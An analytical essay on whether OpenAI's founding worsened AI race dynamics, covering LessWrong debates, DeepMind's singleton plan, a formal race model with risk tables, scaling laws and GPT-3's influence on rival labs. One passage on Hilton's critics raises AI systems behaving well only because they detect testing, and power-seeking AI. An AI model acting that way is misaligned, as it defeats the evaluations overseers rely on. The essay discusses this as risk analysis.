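In October 2021 a LessWrong post, *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, quoted Yudkowsky's tweet and asked what cooperation OpenAI had destroyed, and whether people should discuss the subject in public at all. Some feared a culture war that would achieve nothing. Someone who had worked at OpenAI for over five years favoured open discussion, and admitted that the subject had caused them anxiety countless times.

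The most concrete answer listed three harms:

- OpenAI had encouraged an expectation that labs publish their methods and models, which would make it harder for a lab to stay quiet when the stakes were high.
- There were now two leading AGI labs, which would have to agree with each other before either could safely slow down.
- OpenAI had published scaling laws, the measured regularities by which models improve as they grow, along with the methods behind its GPT models. This showed other companies where to put their money.

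The person who wrote the list qualified it, saying that more labs would probably have appeared anyway and that somebody would eventually have found the scaling laws. If a race was inevitable, founding OpenAI might not have been a mistake. They also thought DeepMind was not much better, and that if OpenAI had come first and Musk had then founded DeepMind, the result would have been about as bad.

The first harm has faded because OpenAI stopped publishing the details of its best models. The second has grown, because any agreement to slow down would now also have to include Anthropic and several Chinese developers. OpenAI's share of the blame for the third depends on how soon others would have made the same discoveries.

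Other participants doubted that there had been much cooperation to lose. One pointed out that AI research needed little capital, moved quickly and promised a huge strategic advantage, so an agreement would be harder to reach than one on nuclear weapons or carbon emissions. That seems right about governments and large companies. The argument is less convincing about DeepMind and a few dozen worried researchers in 2015, who might have maintained an informal understanding for some years, but nobody in the discussion gave evidence that they had one.

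Another defence of openness, which the founders had not made, was that it builds trust between rivals. The United States and Russia could reduce their nuclear arsenals because each could inspect the other's. Similarly, a lab that knows what its rivals are doing has less reason to fear that one of them is secretly about to win, and labs need years of sharing to build that trust. The critic who had listed the three harms replied that leading labs could share information with each other without publishing it. This would avoid drawing in new competitors, though the rivals would first have to agree to do it.

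By 2023 some critics had begun to blame their own community. Oliver Habryka, who led Lightcone, told colleagues that January that the ideas of people worried about AI had played a "pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that he would feel better about a world in which none of the three existed, though he was quite uncertain. As far as he could see, learning about the danger had made people excited about AGI rather than hesitant, and people who worried about AGI had then done a large share of the work of building it. Lightcone closed the office that March, partly because Habryka was no longer confident that helping this community grow was good for the world.

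He did consider another explanation in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, which is that the community attracts intelligent people open to strange ideas, who might have been good at AI research whatever they thought about its dangers. If so, the warnings deserve less of the blame. The evidence for the community's influence is also weaker for OpenAI than for Anthropic. OpenAI's founders met safety researchers at conferences and read their work, but they might have acted without that contact, since Musk's distrust of Google might have been enough.

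### Hilton's defence and his change of mind

Jacob Hilton replied to some common complaints about OpenAI, while he was a researcher there, in an August 2022 LessWrong post, "Common misconceptions about OpenAI". He conceded that most employees had not joined mainly to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, but said it was wrong to think that OpenAI's leaders dismissed this risk or did not understand race dynamics.

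On racing, he cited OpenAI's Charter, which commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first and to start helping it. Readers answered that this would apply only at the very end, so a company could keep the promise and still spend the ten years before that pushing everyone else to go faster.

Hilton also disputed the idea that OpenAI's safety researchers had mostly left for Anthropic. Of the seven people on the main alignment team at the time of the split in late 2020, four were still at OpenAI and none were at Anthropic. Critics did not dispute the count but thought it was misleading, because many of the people at OpenAI who cared about safety had worked in other jobs, including engineering.

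The most basic objection was that a company that understood the risk should not build the technology. Hilton answered that OpenAI's leaders and their critics disagreed largely about predictions rather than values. The leaders expected AI to improve more gradually, were more hopeful about making it safe by experimenting with real systems, and were more afraid of what malicious developers might do with it. Hilton expected them to change their minds if they saw clear evidence that they were wrong.

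His critics thought such evidence might never come in time. A weak AI may behave well simply because it can't do much harm, and a more capable one may behave well because it can tell that people are testing it. Either could pass every test and still be dangerous once it had real power. If so, waiting for clear evidence fails in the worst cases. Some alignment researchers disagreed, expecting AI systems to show visible signs of seeking power before it was too late. Hilton's defence is much stronger if they are right.

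He later became less willing to defend the company. In December 2023 he wrote that OpenAI had explained its approach to safety better, which made his post somewhat obsolete, and that he regretted bringing up the Anthropic split. By March 2026 he had added a warning that many of the post's claims were no longer true of OpenAI. He no longer held many of the opinions in the post either, and he cautioned readers that the company and its leaders had "a strong tendency to make misleading statements".

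Hilton's judgment carries more weight than the same words from a long-standing critic because he had worked at OpenAI and publicly vouched for its leadership. However, it concerns how OpenAI behaves, not whether anyone should have founded it. It most weakens the parts of his defence that relied on what the leaders said they believed, including the Charter's promise to stop competing.

Outside critics had been suspicious of such promises for some time. In February 2023, OpenAI said in its statement "Planning for AGI and beyond" that it would significantly change its plans if releasing models became too dangerous. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared the statement to an oil company's promise to act on climate change at some later date.

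OpenAI did at least listen to critics. *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* is by a critic with whom Altman had shared a draft. OpenAI later published a web page about its approach to safety and asked for disagreement. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* welcomed the invitation but objected to both the company's strategy and how it communicated that strategy.

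### Critch's case for more credit

Andrew Critch, a researcher who had worked at MIRI, made a more favourable case in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023). He thought OpenAI had reduced the risk of extinction overall, even though he put humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at around 20% and had signed an open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments.

Critch argued that ChatGPT was helpful enough for people to care about it and unreliable enough for them to see how AI could go wrong, so society could now discuss AI in concrete terms. He also liked OpenAI's testimony to Congress, and its Charter, which gave employees and the public commitments to hold the company to. OpenAI attracted more criticism than other labs partly because it said and released more. Critch feared that punishing it for this, which he called "shooting the messenger", would teach other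 companies to keep quiet.

His view makes more sense given the disaster he expected. He put the chance of extinction from a single out-of-control AI at 15% to 25%. His larger worry, at about 50%, was that many AI systems, each obeying its owner, would together push the economy beyond human control. A technical solution to alignment would not prevent that, but laws and public understanding might, so he had good reason to value a product that alerted people to the danger.

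Critch blamed Microsoft for much of what he disliked. He wanted regulators to stop it from training large AI models, and more responsible investors to buy it out of OpenAI. One reader replied that Microsoft could act as it did only because OpenAI had chosen to work with it, and that this was fairly predictable. The objection is good because Critch credited OpenAI with the effects of its products but left out the effects of the partnership that paid for them.

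Other readers asked whether the public would have become concerned about AI risk without OpenAI. Google may have been only months from releasing something similar. If another company's product would have alarmed people at about the same stage of AI progress, OpenAI deserves little credit for the alarm. And if OpenAI caused AI to reach that stage sooner, it helped create the situation that alarmed people.

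One reply to Critch used two deliberately simple models of AI progress to explain what OpenAI's effect depends on. In the first, AGI arrives when computing becomes cheap enough, regardless of what anyone discovers. In that case, OpenAI's early models didn't make AGI arrive any sooner, and they gave researchers something to study and the public a preview. In the second, AGI arrives when somebody has made the necessary discoveries, so OpenAI brought the date closer by making some of them early and showing everyone else that they worked. The writer thought the real world was nearer to the second model and that OpenAI had therefore done more harm than good, though it was probably better than most companies that might have taken its place.

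Someone else answered that years spent on safety before language models existed might have been mostly wasted, because researchers had wrong ideas about what advanced AI would look like. If so, OpenAI also made useful safety work possible sooner. But that helps only if AGI doesn't arrive sooner by the same amount. If AGI always comes, say, fifteen years after language models, then getting both three years earlier still leaves fifteen years for useful work.

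A related defence is that speeding up AI does little harm if somebody else would soon have done the same work. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* rejects this, along with the argument that labs should extract as many abilities as possible from existing systems to avoid surprises later. It says a merely plausible argument is not enough to justify advancing AI. Every lab can also use the first defence, so ten labs that each bring AI forward by a few months, on the grounds that a few months hardly matter, may together bring it forward by years.

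### Do worried lab chiefs make a halt more likely?

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all said publicly that AI could cause human extinction. Some people have argued that this is a benefit of AI labs being founded by people who worried about the risk. Without those founders, the leading developers would probably have been ordinary technology companies telling the public that there was nothing to fear. A government has a better reason to stop a technology when the people who stand to profit from it say that it could kill everyone.

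Leahy and Gabe supported part of this argument in October 2023. Connor Leahy, the programmer who had once copied GPT-2, was by then campaigning against AGI development. They wrote that stopping it becomes easier whenever a leader, investor or major employee at one of the labs states their beliefs about it more clearly, because people with less status follow their example. But they were asking lab leaders to be more honest, not arguing that the labs should exist.

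The rebuttal is that AI's capabilities changed people's minds, regardless of who built it. Leading scientists already knew the arguments about extinction and took them more seriously once they saw what the models could do. If AI had reached the same level a few years later without OpenAI, those scientists would have given the same warnings, and the public could have believed them rather than the companies.

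A chief executive's warning has a force that a scientist's lacks, because it goes against the speaker's financial interest. But it loses some of that force when the company keeps building. Listeners may decide that the danger can't be very serious, or that the warning is meant to advertise the product's power. OpenAI was still giving such mixed signals in September 2026, when Fortune reported that the company had described how AI was accelerating its work while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, laid out growing dangers. No government has halted the development of frontier AI so far. If one eventually does, and cites the warnings of the people building it, the argument will look much stronger than it does now.

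## Did OpenAI start a race with DeepMind?

Ben Hoffman's and Yudkowsky's complaints hold only if there was something for OpenAI to spoil in 2015. Hoffman thought it was DeepMind's lead, while Yudkowsky thought it was an emerging spirit of cooperation. The best-documented candidate for either is Demis Hassabis's plan, in which he hoped one careful project would gather the best researchers, get well ahead of everyone else, and finish AGI slowly and safely.

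### The singleton plan

Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a world in which one body makes the most important decisions and nobody can challenge it. In AI, people also use the word for a single project that reaches AGI without a close competitor. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis for his history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), writes that Hassabis thought a singleton offered the best chance of safe AI. Hassabis sometimes talked about taking an elite group of scientists to a secluded research centre to work only on safe superintelligence. The usual comparison was with the Manhattan Project.

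For this to work, most of the best researchers had to join one project, and that project had to stay ahead until AGI was close. Whoever controlled it then had to choose to slow down, and the time they gained had to be enough to make the system safe.

DeepMind's leaders also wanted outsiders to oversee their work, and pressed Google to agree to an ethics and safety board. The board met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended and heard DeepMind's plans. Four months later, both men were backing OpenAI. Mallaby writes that believers in the singleton plan saw the founding of OpenAI as "the Fall", when the serpent brought evil into the garden. Hassabis had invited the two men in good faith, and felt that they had used what they heard to double-cross him.

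The emails in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show that Musk was already planning a rival lab when he met DeepMind's safety board. On 25 May 2015, more than two months before the meeting, Altman asked him whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", saying it would be good for someone other than Google to develop AI first. Altman sent an outline of the lab in June, and Musk replied, "Agree on all". That makes Musk's attendance look worse, at least if he kept quiet about the plan, but he didn't get the idea from the meeting.

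In a video clip that circulated in June 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said Hassabis had planned to reach AGI first with Google's resources and then use the lead to work on safety, until OpenAI's founding "torpedoed" the plan. In his account, Musk, Altman and Sutskever didn't trust Hassabis with that much power, so they created a "countervailing force" that would distribute the power. He said the founders feared Hassabis would become an "AGI dictator", but Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google* presents this as a claim that Hassabis planned to become one. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI years after its founding and drew on the emails from Musk's lawsuit, so his account interprets the same evidence and doesn't independently confirm it.

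### Why a second lab looked safer

Unlike Hassabis, Altman was asking whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. In an email of May 2015, he said he had decided that the answer was "almost definitely not", which left only the question of who should build it. In June he proposed using the first general AI for "individual empowerment". He called this the distributed version of the future and thought it was the safest.

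OpenAI's founders believed that DeepMind wanted to concentrate control of AGI. In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017, during a dispute over control of OpenAI, Sutskever and Brockman reminded Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid "an AGI dictatorship" and that all three of them feared Hassabis could create one. They were explaining why Musk shouldn't have absolute control either, so they applied the same principle to their own side.

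They had little evidence against Hassabis as a person. The emails cite nothing he had said or done that suggested he wanted to rule anyone. According to Mallaby, Musk called him an evil genius and offered as evidence that Hassabis had once worked on a computer game called *Evil Genius*. Musk had tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014, and Mallaby thinks he was still bitter about losing it to Google.

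They had better grounds for worrying about Google. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk testified in April 2026 that OpenAI began because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had called him a speciesist, someone prejudiced in favour of his own species, for worrying that AI might replace humanity. Musk was suing OpenAI and had reasons to present his motives well. But if his account is right, one of the most powerful people at DeepMind's parent company thought it was prejudiced to prefer humans to machines.

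The founders could have worried about Hassabis controlling AGI even if they thought well of him, because a decent person with unlimited power may change, or lose control of the project to someone less decent. Sutskever and Brockman raised a similar concern with Musk, who insisted that he didn't want to control AGI. They feared that he would keep control as the company got closer to building it, whatever he intended in 2017. This is a good argument against relying on any one founder, and it applied to Hassabis's plan too unless an independent board had real authority over him.

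A second lab is a poor remedy, however, if one of the two still wins outright, because the winner ends up with the power anyway and has raced to get it. The founders began by wanting to distribute AGI, but Sutskever's July 2017 plan for an "overwhelming hardware advantage" would have made OpenAI the single leader. By then they wanted to be the trustworthy winner, and so did Hassabis. Musk has since moved further in the same direction. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* points out that he is now developing AGI inside SpaceX, a for-profit company that he controls. SpaceX is also the company that hosted DeepMind's safety board.

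### How a rival can make disaster more likely

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written two years before OpenAI's launch, presents a simple mathematical model of a race to build the first powerful AI. The model helps separate the factors that make a second team dangerous.

Each team has a capability, *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. It then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

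The maximum capability, *µ*, determines how much skill matters relative to corner-cutting. A team that abandons all its precautions gains one point. If capabilities run from 0 to 10, one point rarely changes the winner. If they run only from 0 to 0.5, the least able team can beat the most able one by taking no precautions while the other takes all of them.

Teams also differ in how much they mind losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, while at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

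Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. On the other hand, with *n* equally careful teams it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and its AI is now slightly more dangerous in all of those cases, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting precautions until the gain equals the cost. This happens at

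*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

so the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*). If *µ* is at least as large as *en*, cutting precautions never pays, and the risk is zero.

When *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, skipping all safety precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest skill to the highest, and each team considers losing as bad as a disaster. A team with no rivals chooses complete safety, so the risk is 0%.

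Suppose two teams begin with complete safety, and each has a 50% chance of winning with an AI that works. If one lowers its safety level to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%. Its AI now works only 90% of the time, but its overall chance of success still rises to about 53.6%. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep lowering safety until they reach 0.5, where the risk of disaster is 50% and each team has a 25% chance of success. With a third team, the safety level falls to one third and the risk rises to 67%.

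The formulas give very different answers when one of the assumptions changes:

| Number of teams | Full enmity, *µ* = 1 | Half the enmity | Twice the range of skill | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two | 50% | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| Three | 67% | 33% | 33% | 75% |

A second lab adds no risk if the teams are half as hostile, or if skill counts for twice as much. But OpenAI's founders were very hostile to a DeepMind victory. Musk's "one mind to rule the world" expresses an enmity close to 1. Their distrust made a second lab seem necessary, but it could also make that lab dangerous.

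The last column shows that, surprisingly, more information makes the race worse. When every team knows how capable the others are, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. With full enmity, a leader who is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, because if it were any more careful, the runner-up could cut corners and win. On this view, OpenAI's early habit of publishing results was dangerous because it helped rivals see how close they were. But Armstrong and colleagues also accept that secrecy can damage trust, and trust reduces enmity. The people on LessWrong who compared openness to arms inspections had a similar effect in mind.

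Extra teams can even lower the risk slightly. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With full enmity and capabilities ranging from 0 to 6, adding a third team lowers the risk from 3.7% to 3.1%.

Much of the case for the singleton plan depends on the zeros in the first row of the table. A lone team's risk is zero only because complete safety is possible and the team loses nothing by waiting. A real company has shareholders who want a return, and its researchers may not know how to make AGI safe at any speed. Suppose an impatient owner would settle for a safety level of 0.6 even without competition. The lone lab's risk is then 40%, and if two labs would still settle at 0.5, the second lab raises the risk by 10 percentage points rather than 50.

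Other assumptions in the model push towards a bleak result. It assumes that precautions always slow a team down, although in practice some safety work makes a product more useful. It also assumes that only the first AI matters, that the teams can't negotiate, and that no government can stop them. Another assumption makes the result less bleak. The only disaster in the model is an AI that goes wrong, so a dictator with a reliable AI counts as a success, even though OpenAI's founders were afraid of that outcome.

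### Who was racing before 2019?

OpenAI competed with DeepMind for staff from the day it launched. That morning, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day to try to kill the lab. He said DeepMind's people had been "literally cornering people" at NIPS, the field's main conference. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each of them to promise to ignore other offers.

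Musk kept pressing OpenAI to move quickly. In February 2016 he guessed that DeepMind's chance of building human-level AI would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He asked for "a high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months. By January 2018 he thought OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google".

Brockman agreed that OpenAI had to change course, and replied with a plan for custom hardware, a massive data centre and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020, up from about 40 at the start of 2017. In the same email he wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI would not destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". He saw no conflict between this plan and his refusal to race, partly because he believed OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in broad outline, within three years, though nearly nine years later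 nobody has solved it. A lab that expects to solve safety by 2021 has little reason to worry about going faster in 2018, so such optimism can keep a race going even among people who sincerely don't want one.

Some staff did worry. When Musk left the board in February 2018, he and Altman took questions from 50 or 60 employees, nearly the whole company. Joshua Achiam, who had joined the staff full-time two months earlier and is now OpenAI's chief futurist, described the meeting to the jury in 2026. Musk announced that Tesla would speed up its AI work and might recruit the same engineers as OpenAI. He was unhappy with OpenAI's progress toward overtaking DeepMind and wanted to move faster on his own. According to The American Bazaar (2026), Achiam testified that Musk feared another company would reach AGI first and might misuse it.

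Several members of the safety staff asked what would happen if Musk set off a race. Achiam told Musk that racing to AGI was unsafe because so much about it was unknown, and that building it before making sure it was safe would be reckless. "He snapped and called me a jackass," Achiam told the jury. At the next staff meeting, Achiam's colleagues gave him a small trophy of a golden jackass, inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety."

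Achiam was a witness for OpenAI, and he admitted under cross-examination that he had held more than $10 million of its equity, Local News Matters reported. His story also makes OpenAI look good, because in it Musk is reckless and everyone else applauds the person who stands up to him. But Musk's emails from the weeks before the meeting show the same impatience. The episode is good evidence that people at OpenAI understood the danger of a race by early 2018, but weaker evidence that OpenAI itself was being reckless, because Musk had in mind a race he would run from Tesla.

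Evidence that DeepMind raced against OpenAI is harder to find. DeepMind competed for researchers, if Altman's information was right. Brockman claimed that Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI, an industry group that promotes responsible AI, "to steal OpenAI's thunder". Brockman was guessing at a rival's motive, and even if he was right, the competition produced a forum for discussing safety rather than a shortcut on safety.

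OpenAI also helped DeepMind directly by publishing its research, which can speed up even a competitor that doesn't feel threatened. In July 2017 Sutskever proudly reported that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to teach simulated figures to run and jump over obstacles.

DeepMind doesn't seem to have felt very threatened by OpenAI. Mallaby writes that Hassabis and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's work as brute-force engineering with no intelligence. Around 2019 DeepMind underestimated how much models would improve with size, and it fell behind for a while. If it had felt threatened, it would probably have copied OpenAI sooner.

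In these years OpenAI was trying to catch up with DeepMind, and there is little sign that DeepMind sped up because of it. Neither lab had many safety precautions to cut, because they were training programs to play games and move robot hands. A program that played the video game Dota 2 didn't need months of testing before it was used. The labs competed over people, pay and hardware, which may have brought AGI closer but is different from the cutting of precautions that Armstrong and colleagues modelled. Signs that Google was under pressure to cut precautions are much easier to find after the release of ChatGPT.

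### Did DeepMind have a lead to lose?

Hassabis's plan faced serious obstacles even without OpenAI, and the most immediate was Google. The safety board that met at SpaceX did not become a lasting check on the company. DeepMind's leaders then sought more independent governance within Google, in an effort code-named Project Mario. Mustafa Suleyman had been the keenest of them on an ethics and safety board. By about 2017, there was considerable tension between Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who was focused on nearer-term matters. The negotiations went on for years, and The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended them.

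This failure supports both sides. DeepMind's leaders probably meant what they said about safety, since people who only wanted to look responsible would hardly have spent years asking their owner to give up power. But Google refused. If DeepMind had come close to AGI with a year's lead, Google would have decided how to use that year, and its executives would have had to explain to shareholders why they were holding back an enormously valuable product.

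OpenAI may deserve a little of the blame for the failure. Two of the outsiders whom DeepMind trusted with its plans were soon funding a competitor, which can't have made Google more willing to accept outside oversight. But Google had enough reason to refuse anyway, because few companies willingly give up control of a laboratory they paid hundreds of millions of dollars for.

Google Brain, another AI group inside Google, was better equipped than DeepMind. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Brain had about 100,000 graphics processors and Facebook's AI lab had 15,000 to 20,000. DeepMind allowed each researcher about 50, and had rented 5,000 from Brain for AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. He had heard that Brain's experiments sometimes used up DeepMind's allowance. OpenAI had 600. These are a competitor's estimates, but the gaps are so large that moderate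 errors wouldn't change the overall comparison.

Other big companies were also paying heavily to catch up, so OpenAI joined a market for talent that was already very competitive. Facebook offered more for DeepMind than Google did, and according to Mallaby, Hassabis refused because Mark Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. In 2014, the Chinese search company Baidu hired Andrew Ng, a founder of Google Brain, to run its research. By early 2016, Brockman had heard that Facebook had offered one of OpenAI's founding researchers about $1.25 million a year.

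Someone who blames OpenAI can reply that these companies were competing to improve adverts, search and photo tagging, and were not trying to build AGI. That is mostly true. In 2015 DeepMind was the only major lab with AGI as its stated goal, and OpenAI became the second. A rival with the same goal is more threatening than one that only hires from the same universities, and its presence also signals to investors and graduates that AGI is worth pursuing.

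But the singleton plan needed the big companies to stay uninterested until AGI was close. DeepMind's progress would have become more obvious as it got closer, and Facebook and Baidu already had the researchers and computers to switch to pursuing AGI themselves. Secrecy might have delayed them, but it would have been hard to maintain because researchers expected to publish and moved between employers, and DeepMind itself was announcing its successes.

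Musk also would not have been content to watch DeepMind carry out its plan, even if Altman had never emailed him. He had tried to buy DeepMind before he helped start OpenAI, and he would still have been rich, frightened of Google and angry with Hassabis. But he might have taken years to act, as he did between leaving OpenAI and launching xAI.

Saying that OpenAI started the race also understates DeepMind's role. The race "was started by the people who warned about it", according to *EP 4* of the podcast *The Last Invention*, which counts Hassabis among them, along with Altman, Musk and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Since 2010, Hassabis had been following a plan to reach AGI before anyone else, which is a plan to win a race even if he hoped to have no rivals. Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable.

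OpenAI turned one serious AGI project into two, and its founders saw DeepMind as an opponent from the beginning. In that sense it started the race. But it probably did not wreck a plan that was on course to succeed. Even if each of the four things the plan needed had an independent 60% chance of going right, which is a generous assumption, all four would go right only about 13% of the time. OpenAI could have destroyed only the part of that chance that Facebook, Google's own executives and Musk would have left intact.

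Whether that loss is small depends on how good the alternatives seem. Someone who believes that several competing labs can learn to control AI as they go would see giving up a few percentage points for a check on Google as a fair trade. But Yudkowsky puts humanity's chances close to zero as things stand, so to him a plan with even a 5% chance of working would have been the best one available.

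## Did GPT-3 draw rivals into large language models?

In the first half of 2020, OpenAI published formulas for how language models improve as they grow, and then GPT-3, a model ten times larger than any comparable one before it. Within two years, other developers had announced at least eight language models with more than 100 billion parameters. If GPT-3 drew those developers in, OpenAI brought powerful AI closer and increased the number of organisations building it. OpenAI is much less responsible for those effects if the developers would have built large models anyway.

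### The scaling laws

A language model's error, or "loss", is high when it gave a low probability to the token (a word or a piece of one) that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters at OpenAI and measured how the loss fell as they added parameters, text and computing power. With enough text and a well-chosen model size, they found that

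*L* = (*C*₀/*C*)⁰·⁰⁵

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the computing power that goes into training, and *C*₀ is a constant of about 310 million petaflop-days. (A petaflop-day is the work of a machine that performs a million billion operations a second for a day.)

If *C* rises tenfold, the loss is multiplied by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or about 0.89, so it falls by 11%. For example, the loss is 2.66 with one petaflop-day of computing and 2.37 with ten. The typical probability the model gives to the right token therefore rises from about 7% to a little over 9%. Each further tenfold increase in computing lowers the loss by another 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing.

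This return looks poor, but it was very regular. The formula held across a 100-million-fold range of computing power, and the exact shape of the network hardly mattered. A lab could therefore train some cheap models, draw the curve and estimate the loss of an expensive model before paying for it. Kaplan and colleagues also advised labs to use most of any extra computing power to train larger models, and to increase the amount of training text only slightly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this advice with leading to models as large as GPT-3.

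Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had also reported the same pattern in 2017, in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) lists alongside OpenAI's paper. So by early 2020 anyone who followed the field could expect the loss to keep falling for a while. It was much less clear what a lower loss would be good for, because a model that predicts text 11% better might have learned to translate or might only have become better at placing commas.

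### What GPT-3 could do

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens of text. About 60% of the text came from filtered web pages, and the rest came from books, Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had linked to. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so GPT-3 needed about 3.15 × 10²³ operations, or around 3,600 petaflop-days. OpenAI trained it on a cluster that Microsoft provided.

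GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but was more than 100 times larger. The way it handled new tasks surprised people. Until then, developers usually had to "fine-tune" a language model for each task, which meant training it further on thousands of examples. With GPT-3, a user could type a few English words with their French translations, then another English word, and the model would supply its translation without any change to the model's parameters. Brown and colleagues called this few-shot learning and typically gave the model between 10 and 100 examples.

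On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, GPT-3 got 71% right after seeing some examples and 64% without any. Google's best comparable model, T5, had reached 60% after fine-tuning for the task. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, GPT-3 raised the record from 68% to 86%. It did worse than fine-tuned models on several other tests, and it was bad at judging whether one sentence implies another. But larger models in the series generally made better use of the examples, and the loss stayed close to the predicted curve as computing increased another hundredfold.

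### Why a demonstration can matter more than a method

Suppose a research manager in 2019 is considering a language model that would cost $10 million to train. It would be worth $30 million if it proved useful and nothing if it didn't. If she thinks there is a 20% chance of success, the expected value is $6 million and she turns the project down. Then a rival builds such a model and it works. She now thinks her own chance is 80%, so the expected value is $24 million and she approves the project. The rival's success has shown her that the money probably won't be wasted, even if she has learned nothing new about how to build the model.

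These numbers are invented, but some researchers did have such doubts. Shortly before GPT-3 appeared, another group compared two recent record-holders on LAMBADA, one twice the size of the other, and found that the larger did only 1.5% better. They argued that continuing to enlarge models by orders of magnitude was not the way forward. Brown and colleagues quoted this argument and answered it with GPT-3's score on the same test.

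*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) describes a workshop where researchers discussed GPT-3. They found it remarkable that its abilities came merely from a larger model and more text, and several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3. Executives, not these researchers, approve budgets, but they tend to ask such people for advice.

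This also limits what OpenAI could have achieved through secrecy. It never released GPT-3's weights, yet anyone who used the model through OpenAI's servers could see that the spending had produced a capable model. The first atomic bomb had a similar effect on other governments, which learned that a bomb was possible without seeing the design. OpenAI would have had to hide the model itself to avoid encouraging its rivals, which would have prevented it from selling access.

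GPT-3 could only have changed the plans of labs that had doubts about large language models and had the resources to act once convinced. It would have had little effect on a lab that was already convinced, so its influence on each rival depends heavily on what that rival was doing before May 2020.

### What rivals built before and after

The table lists the main models by the date their developers published or announced them. In the last column, "reason" means the developers presented GPT-3 as a motive for their work, and "benchmark" means they compared their model's results with GPT-3's.

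| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Use of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Transformer | Google | 0.2 | |
| October 2018 | BERT | Google | 0.3 | |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 | |
| September 2019 | Megatron | Nvidia | 8.3 | |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 | |
| January 2020 | Meena | Google | 2.6 | |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 | |
| **May 2020** | **GPT-3** | **OpenAI** | **175** | |
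| March 2021 to February 2022 | GPT-Neo, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX | EleutherAI | 2.7, 6 and 20 | Reason and benchmark |
| April 2021 | PanGu-α | Huawei | 200 | Reason |
| May 2021 | HyperCLOVA | Naver | 204 | Reason |
| May 2021 | LaMDA | Google | 137 | Example of what scale can do |
| August 2021 | Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 | Benchmark |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 | Benchmark |
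| December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | 280 | Benchmark |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 | Benchmark |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | 540 | Benchmark |
| May 2022 | OPT | Meta | 175 | Reason and benchmark |

Some of these developers were clearly following OpenAI. Connor Leahy and others started EleutherAI, a volunteer group, in July 2020 to build an open version of GPT-3. Meta gave its largest OPT model the same number of parameters as GPT-3 so that outside researchers could study an equivalent model. Huawei and the South Korean company Naver set out to do in Chinese and Korean what GPT-3 had done mainly in English.

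A comparison with GPT-3 is weaker evidence, because researchers compare a new model with the best existing one whatever their reason for building it. When Google DeepMind (2021) announced Gopher, it published a chart of Gopher's scores next to GPT-3's, and it would have done so even if the project had begun years earlier.

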